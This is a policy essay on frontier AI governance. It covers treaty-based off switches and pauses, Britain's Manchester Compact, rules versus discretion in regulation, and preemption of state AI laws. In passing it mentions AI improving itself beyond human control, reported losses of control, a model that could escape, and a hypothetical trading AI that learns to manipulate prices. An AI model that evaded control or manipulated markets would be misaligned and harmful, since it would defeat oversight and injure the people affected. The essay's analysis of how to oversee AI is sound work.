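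Deadlock could also block inspections. The draft requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

Scher and colleagues offer partial answers in their proposed treaty. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence operations and see everything the treaty's technical body knew. The body's director could tighten some limits for 30 days without waiting for the council. Training runs between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could block one. An off switch could similarly let either country order a pause of, say, 30 days, but require both to agree to extend it.

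But a power that one country can use alone is easy to abuse. A government whose companies were behind could call a pause just before a rival's big training run, and inspectors could pass on what they learned about the rival's methods. Limiting each country to one pause a year would reduce the temptation, and so would applying every pause equally to the country that called it. Neither would help much if the leading country had more to lose from a pause. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and might expose secrets.

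They reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence if nobody can control the result. This argument would persuade a government that shares MIRI's view of the danger, but one that thinks control is likely would see a halt as giving up a large military and economic advantage. Barnett and Scher call support from decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building a switch, and they are probably right. In September the US government hesitated even over British testers, and admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres would be a much bigger concession.

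A government could also use the switch against its own citizens. Barnett and Scher rate this kind of risk as medium even for their preferred plan, because a government that controls a country's chips could decide who may use AI. They argue that a treaty with equal duties for every member is safer than letting one government or a handful of company executives control superintelligence. Baker and colleagues propose that any mechanism that can shut down chips should require approval from several parties. That would make abuse harder but deadlock more likely, and no design seems to avoid both risks.

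Scher and colleagues sketch a way for countries to build this ability gradually, starting with joint declarations, chip tracking and research on verification. The United States and China would later exchange confidential lists of their data centres and most dangerous systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come only after both had tested ways to verify compliance. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, and either side could back out without having given up its lead.

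### The Manchester Compact and existing agreements

Britain is trying to start something like this. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global agreement on AI. He presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

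The plan acquired a name on 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

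- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first aim comes closest to an off switch, but the announcement doesn't specify who would step in, whether they could stop a company in another country, or how anyone would check. The second and third would build the information channels and testing that an off switch would need. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help with testing, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

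*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for global AI bodies, treats the G20 as an informal club that builds political consensus, and puts bodies that enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies in separate categories. Clubs can move quickly and sometimes help bring about stricter arrangements. But the G20 has no inspectors and cannot make binding law, so a Compact agreed there would need a separate treaty before it could stop anyone from developing AI. Britain will also have no domestic law to offer as a model, since Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislation there will wait for the international agreement.

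As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force appears to let countries jointly halt development. The EU comes closest. Its 27 members have given the European Commission the power to withdraw a model from their shared market, but not to stop its training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires countries that join it to consider whether they need a moratorium on particular uses, but each country decides for itself. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but it covers only that use.

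The UN Security Council has a much older and broader power under the UN Charter. It can declare almost anything a threat to international peace and order every member state to act against the threat, which could in principle include shutting down an AI project. The United States and China can both veto such an order, and the Council would have no chip register or trained inspectors to check whether anyone had obeyed.

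## What fixed rules do better

Broad discretion is of little use when the people who hold it can't agree to act, as vetoes in the UN Security Council show. Fixed rules are less vulnerable to this problem because lawmakers decide in advance, so officials don't need to find the will to act when a problem arises. This matters for AI because officials may have to intervene during a race between very rich companies.

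### Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards

Legal scholars usually contrast rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know what the rule requires before they set off, but a judge may decide what the standard required only after a crash. In AI law, a duty to report an incident within 72 hours is a rule, while a duty to take "adequate" precautions is a standard that leaves much of the decision to officials and courts.

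Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. A standard costs more to apply, because each company, and later each judge, has to work out what it means. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar cases, because lawmakers can do the research once instead of companies and judges repeating it for each case. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because it costs them less to find out what it requires.

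Suppose a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $500,000 in lawyers and experts each time someone applies it. The rule is then cheaper if it lasts for more than 20 cases. The United States has only about five frontier developers, but a single developer can produce many cases. At the pace of six releases in three months that Frazier and Rozenshtein mention, a rule on pre-release tests would pay for itself in ten months. A rule on reporting losses of control might do so even sooner, since OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 of them. Orders to halt a model are much rarer. If there were one a year, a rule that specified exactly when to halt would take 20 years to pay for itself, and it would be out of date long before then.

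Someone also has to decide what a standard requires. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but according to Bullock, its law does not explicitly empower any agency to define them. Until courts do so, auditors and the companies that pay them will largely decide what the phrase means. A short list of required checks would be crude, but auditors and companies would find it harder to weaken.

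Kaplow's cost comparison cannot settle the most important choices, because the expense of writing a rule is trivial beside the damage from a catastrophe or from wrongly stopping a valuable model. The main consideration is which approach leads to fewer mistakes. Kaplow points out that this depends partly on how detailed the law is, which is separate from whether lawmakers supply its content before or after people act. Rules can make fine distinctions, such as the FRONTIER Act's three tiers of developers. But as Kolt and colleagues argue, rules that try to anticipate every contingency in a complex system are inherently limited, and more detail does not help against a danger nobody thought of.

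### Time inconsistency

The best argument for rules is that discretion leads to what economists call time inconsistency, even when officials are well informed and competent. A government announces the best plan, but after people have made their own decisions, it has good reason to abandon the plan. People expect this and ignore the announcement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could firmly commit to building no dams there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best thing to do, so people build the houses and the government builds the dams.

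The same thing can happen with a dangerous AI model. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer, and safeguards would cost the developer 5. Without them, the release would cause the public an expected loss of 20. The authority announces that it will block any model without safeguards. By release day, however, hospitals and businesses have planned around the model, and blocking it would cause a loss of 30. This is more than the expected loss of 20 from the release, so the authority allows it. Because the developer foresaw this, it did not spend the 5 on safeguards.

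Under a rule that nobody can waive, the developer gains 5 if it pays for the safeguards and nothing if it doesn't, so it pays. The public avoids the loss of 20, and the authority never has to block anything. Every decision in the first version was reasonable at the time, but the outcome was much worse.

A power to intervene can deter a developer even if the power is not certain to be used. In this example, the developer pays for safeguards if it thinks the chance of being blocked is above 50 per cent. An authority with a 30 per cent chance of deciding to intervene, like the politically constrained one described earlier, would not deter it. The developer can also lower the chance of being blocked by signing up important customers early, much as each new house on the flood plain makes a dam more likely. The worked example on options and rules treated the chance of danger as fixed, so it understated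 the value of a rule that makes companies more careful.

This argument has two main problems when applied to AI. First, a rule helps only if the government cannot drop it, and a legislature facing a loss of 30 is as tempted to drop it as an official would be. Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. That may work for taxes, but two years is longer than the dangerous period in Li Gan's scenario. Second, the rule may be wrong. If the required safeguards are useless, a rule that nobody can waive will stop a valuable model for no benefit.

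The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as officials settle them beforehand. A legally binding if-then commitment is a rule of this kind. It should work better than the companies' own promises to pause, which they revised once competition made keeping them inconvenient.

Governments have also dealt with time inconsistency by changing who makes the decision. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to research on this problem. An independent central bank uses judgement to set interest rates, but it has a narrow goal, and politicians facing an election cannot easily overrule it. An AI regulator with similar independence could make credible threats without following a rigid rule.

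It would be hard to create an independent agency in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, going further than its interim rulings of 2025. A body that exists only by executive decision has even less protection. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, began in 2022 under an executive order. The government dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telecommunications companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and is backed by statute, has lasted about 60 years. So even someone who favours discretion needs some fixed law to protect the institution that uses it.

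### Predictability, equal treatment and lobbying

A power to intervene can discourage investment even if nobody uses it. In 1977 Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls later. Similarly, a developer may hesitate to spend billions on a model that an official could forbid for reasons not yet written down. Winter and Bullock measure the cost of their programme mainly in public money, which leaves out this lost investment. The omission matters little for testing or disclosure, but it could matter a lot for a vaguely defined power to halt development.

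Fixed rules reduce uncertainty about what companies must do. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no way to look up in advance how strong its safeguards had to be. A published test would have given it time to prepare and given Commerce a clearer basis for its order. But companies may do just enough to pass. For a hacking test, officials could publish the required level of protection and keep the tasks secret.

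Equal treatment is also easier to check under a rule. There may have been good reasons to treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in June, but outsiders had no common requirement to measure both companies against. Rules don't guarantee fairness, though. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act contains roughly five companies, and a lawmaker who wanted to spare one could move the threshold.

Officials with discretion face constant private lobbying, because every decision is another chance to change their minds. A phone call from David Sacks apparently helped stop the May order on AI testing. Companies also know more than officials about what compliance would cost them, so they can exaggerate the burden case by case. With a fixed rule, much of the lobbying happens while lawmakers are writing it, when the public can at least compare drafts. The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill contained whistleblower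 protections, and *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out within days that the July version had dropped them.

Lobbyists can still win loopholes in a statute, as SB 1047's cost threshold suggests, and these may last longer than a favour from an official. Rules probably resist lobbying best when they are simple, because exceptions are then easy to spot. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommend simple rules because the public can tell when a policymaker departs from them.

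### Two rules that aged badly

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set detailed rules for a problem that soon changed. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of music, so Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to include a system that prevented copies of copies and to pay a royalty on each device. But by 1999 people were copying music on ordinary computers, which the Act's definition of a recorder left out. That year a federal appeals court held that the definition also excluded the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer's hard drive.

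Winter and Bullock contrast this law with the hands-off American approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. The Act did not apply to the next technology, so it failed to protect musicians from it but also did little to hold it back. A narrow rule on AI might fail in the same way, leaving the public with less protection than it expected but allowing useful innovation to continue. That gap would do little harm unless the uncovered models were dangerous.

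Nuclear power is a more worrying case because its regulations continued to apply. Winter and Bullock estimate that they led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. This assumes that without the regulations, power companies would have built many more reactors and burned much less coal, which is hard to prove. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed. High interest rates and poorly managed construction also made reactors expensive. Regulation very likely raised costs, but how much it limited reactor construction is disputed.

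Fixed rules were also probably not the main problem. US regulators repeatedly changed their requirements while companies were building reactors, which forced the companies to redo expensive work. Companies also needed separate licences to build and operate a plant, so they could spend billions without knowing whether they could ever sell electricity. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished in the 1980s but never operated commercially, after local and state officials refused to support an evacuation plan. In 1989 regulators introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction.

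The history of nuclear power is therefore a warning about both heavy regulation and officials who can change their minds after a company has invested. An AI regulator could repeat the second mistake by approving a training run and then inventing new requirements for the finished model. It could avoid much of this by stating before the run which tests the model would have to pass, and adding others only if it found a new danger.

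### Preemption as a rule that removes options

Unlike most rules in this debate, which limit companies, preemption limits state governments, so it can remove institutional options that already exist. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state laws aimed at AI, as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bullock describes the proposal as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

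If the moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which passed two months later, and Congress could not have learned from how it worked. According to Bullock, the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan copied some of its transparency provisions from SB 53 almost word for word. This is what the theory of quasi-option value would predict, because not blocking state laws in 2025 let Congress learn from them and still preempt them later.

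The June draft, then called the Great American AI Act, was much more moderate. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while creating federal requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarks. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards.

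| Proposal | Duration of preemption | State laws displaced | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | 10 years | Most laws aimed at AI | Almost none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent | Laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reports | The same three duties, plus emergency orders |

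National uniformity has advantages. Frontier developers sell the same models across the country, so a strict state can in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislature. If all 50 states required their own safety reports, five developers would have to write 250 versions. Worse, 50 state agencies would compete for the few people who can judge those reports. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, argues that the federal government is far more capable of complicated regulation than any state, and questions how well a financial regulator in New York could oversee software companies in California. The bill's sponsors want uniform standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

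So far, however, the patchwork has mostly not materialized for frontier safety. Bullock considers the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois substantially identical to California's, and CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks. Some differences remain, such as the deadlines for incident reports. A federal law could fix these by creating a single report that every state had to accept, while leaving states free to require stronger protection. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, but they would avoid most of the duplicate paperwork.

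Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current "floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling". How much state law the draft would preempt depends on the meaning of "specifically regulating", a phrase no existing preemption law uses. Bullock would accept the clause if it only replaced state audit, disclosure and incident-reporting duties with the same federal duties. But he thinks a court would probably read it more broadly, and he judged the draft harmful overall as written.

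The three-year limit is a big improvement on ten, but it is still twice as long as Gan's 18-month dangerous period. A state that saw a new danger in model development would have to either persuade Congress to act or wait for the limit to expire. Its preparations might also decay in the meantime, because a legislature has little reason to fund an office that can't enforce its law. Such a trade would be safer if preemption began only once the federal rules were in force. Otherwise, delays at Commerce could leave companies without any rules.

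The July bill's preemption was narrower but permanent. *Congress moves at tech pace* also found a serious drafting flaw. If a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, its ban on state transparency laws could survive, leaving no such law at either level. Adding a single sentence could make the ban lapse if the duties were struck down. However, Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill lets state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports. Those reports would help states decide whether to press for stronger laws. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which avoids most of these problems but provides less uniformity.

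### Designs that mix rules and discretion

Many proposals set one part of the law and leave another open. Bullock considers several of them compatible with radical optionality, including management-based regulation, liability and private regulators.

| Design | What the law fixes | What it leaves open | Main weakness it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based regulation | A duty to write and follow a safety plan | The measures in the plan | Lawmakers know too little to prescribe good safety methods |
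| Liability | Who pays for harm | How to prevent it | Rules miss unforeseen dangers, and officials may decide not to act |
| Licensed private regulators | Goals and conditions for a licence | Detailed requirements and checks | Governments are slow to write rules and hire experts |
| Expiring rules | A requirement and an end date | Whether to renew it | Outdated rules stay in force because nobody repeals them |
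| Binding minimum with discretion above it | A few basic duties | Stronger orders in particular cases | Officials may be too lenient, and rules have gaps |

Management-based regulation, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese advocates, already exists in a basic form under SB 53. It lets companies change their methods without waiting for a new law, but a company can write a poor plan. Bullock cites xAI, whose published framework describes its safety measures only briefly and in general terms but still complies with Californian law. The June federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents. That would fix much of this weakness if officials were willing to reject bad plans.

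Liability requires much less foresight. A court can hold a developer responsible for a kind of harm that no legislator imagined. But a company can lose only what it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would add punitive damages, compulsory insurance, and strict liability for certain harms, so that victims of those harms would not have to prove carelessness. Punitive damages after smaller accidents could make companies take the risk of larger ones more seriously, and insurers would have a reason to inspect the companies they cover. However, no insurer could cover a $10 trillion disaster, so liability cannot replace a power to stop one.

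Liability can make other duties more effective. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give rules consequences, provided that companies that follow them get no blanket exemption. Some companies will want a guarantee that passing an audit protects them from lawsuits. This would make the law more predictable but weaken the incentive to look for dangers that the auditor missed. A reasonable compromise would let a company use a good audit as evidence of care without making it a complete defence.

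Supporters of private regulators worry most about rigid laws. The policy writer Dean Ball, like Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, has proposed a system in which government certifies competing private regulators and companies choose whether to join. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

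Competition between verifiers could produce better tests or easier ones. With about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, each would make up roughly a fifth of the market for the most demanding assessments, and a verifier could hardly afford to lose one as a client. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) proposes rotating the leadership of the bodies that set standards, so that no company dominates them, and continually evaluating the auditors themselves. The July bill would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on whether auditors were still independent. These safeguards are useful, but private regulators would still need a public body that could overrule them, so using them would reduce the government's need for expertise less than it first appears.

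Carvão and colleagues also show how private audits and public rules could work together. In their hypothetical case, an AI trading system learns to manipulate prices illegally by placing orders and then cancelling them. An independent auditor finds the problem, and regulators, companies and civil society groups add a test for it to the standards. Companies that skip the test later face liability. This is a sensible way to learn from repeated, recoverable mistakes, but a poor way to learn about a model that could escape permanently on its first attempt.

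Expiry dates help with outdated rules because lawmakers have to decide whether each one is still worth keeping. But a useful law can also lapse if its renewal gets caught up in an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking competition law. According to Roll Call, objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped to delay the act's long-term renewal. The renewal of an AI safety law could be held up in the same way, and a developer that expected this might postpone expensive safeguards. Expiry makes more sense for severe emergency orders. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

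The most promising of these designs for frontier AI seems to be a binding minimum that officials can add to at their discretion. The minimum could include incident reports, protection of model weights and access for government testers, since these duties are frequent, fairly cheap and likely to remain useful even if predictions about AI are wrong. Officials could order further tests or restrictions for an unusual model. The law could also limit how they intervene. The July bill would make its emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This should prevent improvised orders, but it would also prevent a justified one if the danger fell outside the bill's definition.

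The minimum could also make the authority's threats more credible. If a model failed a specified test, the law could automatically hold its release for two weeks while experts examined the result. A false alarm would usually cause only a short delay. Officials could end the hold early only by publishing signed reasons, so anyone who let a dangerous model through to avoid a difficult fight would have to do so under their own name.
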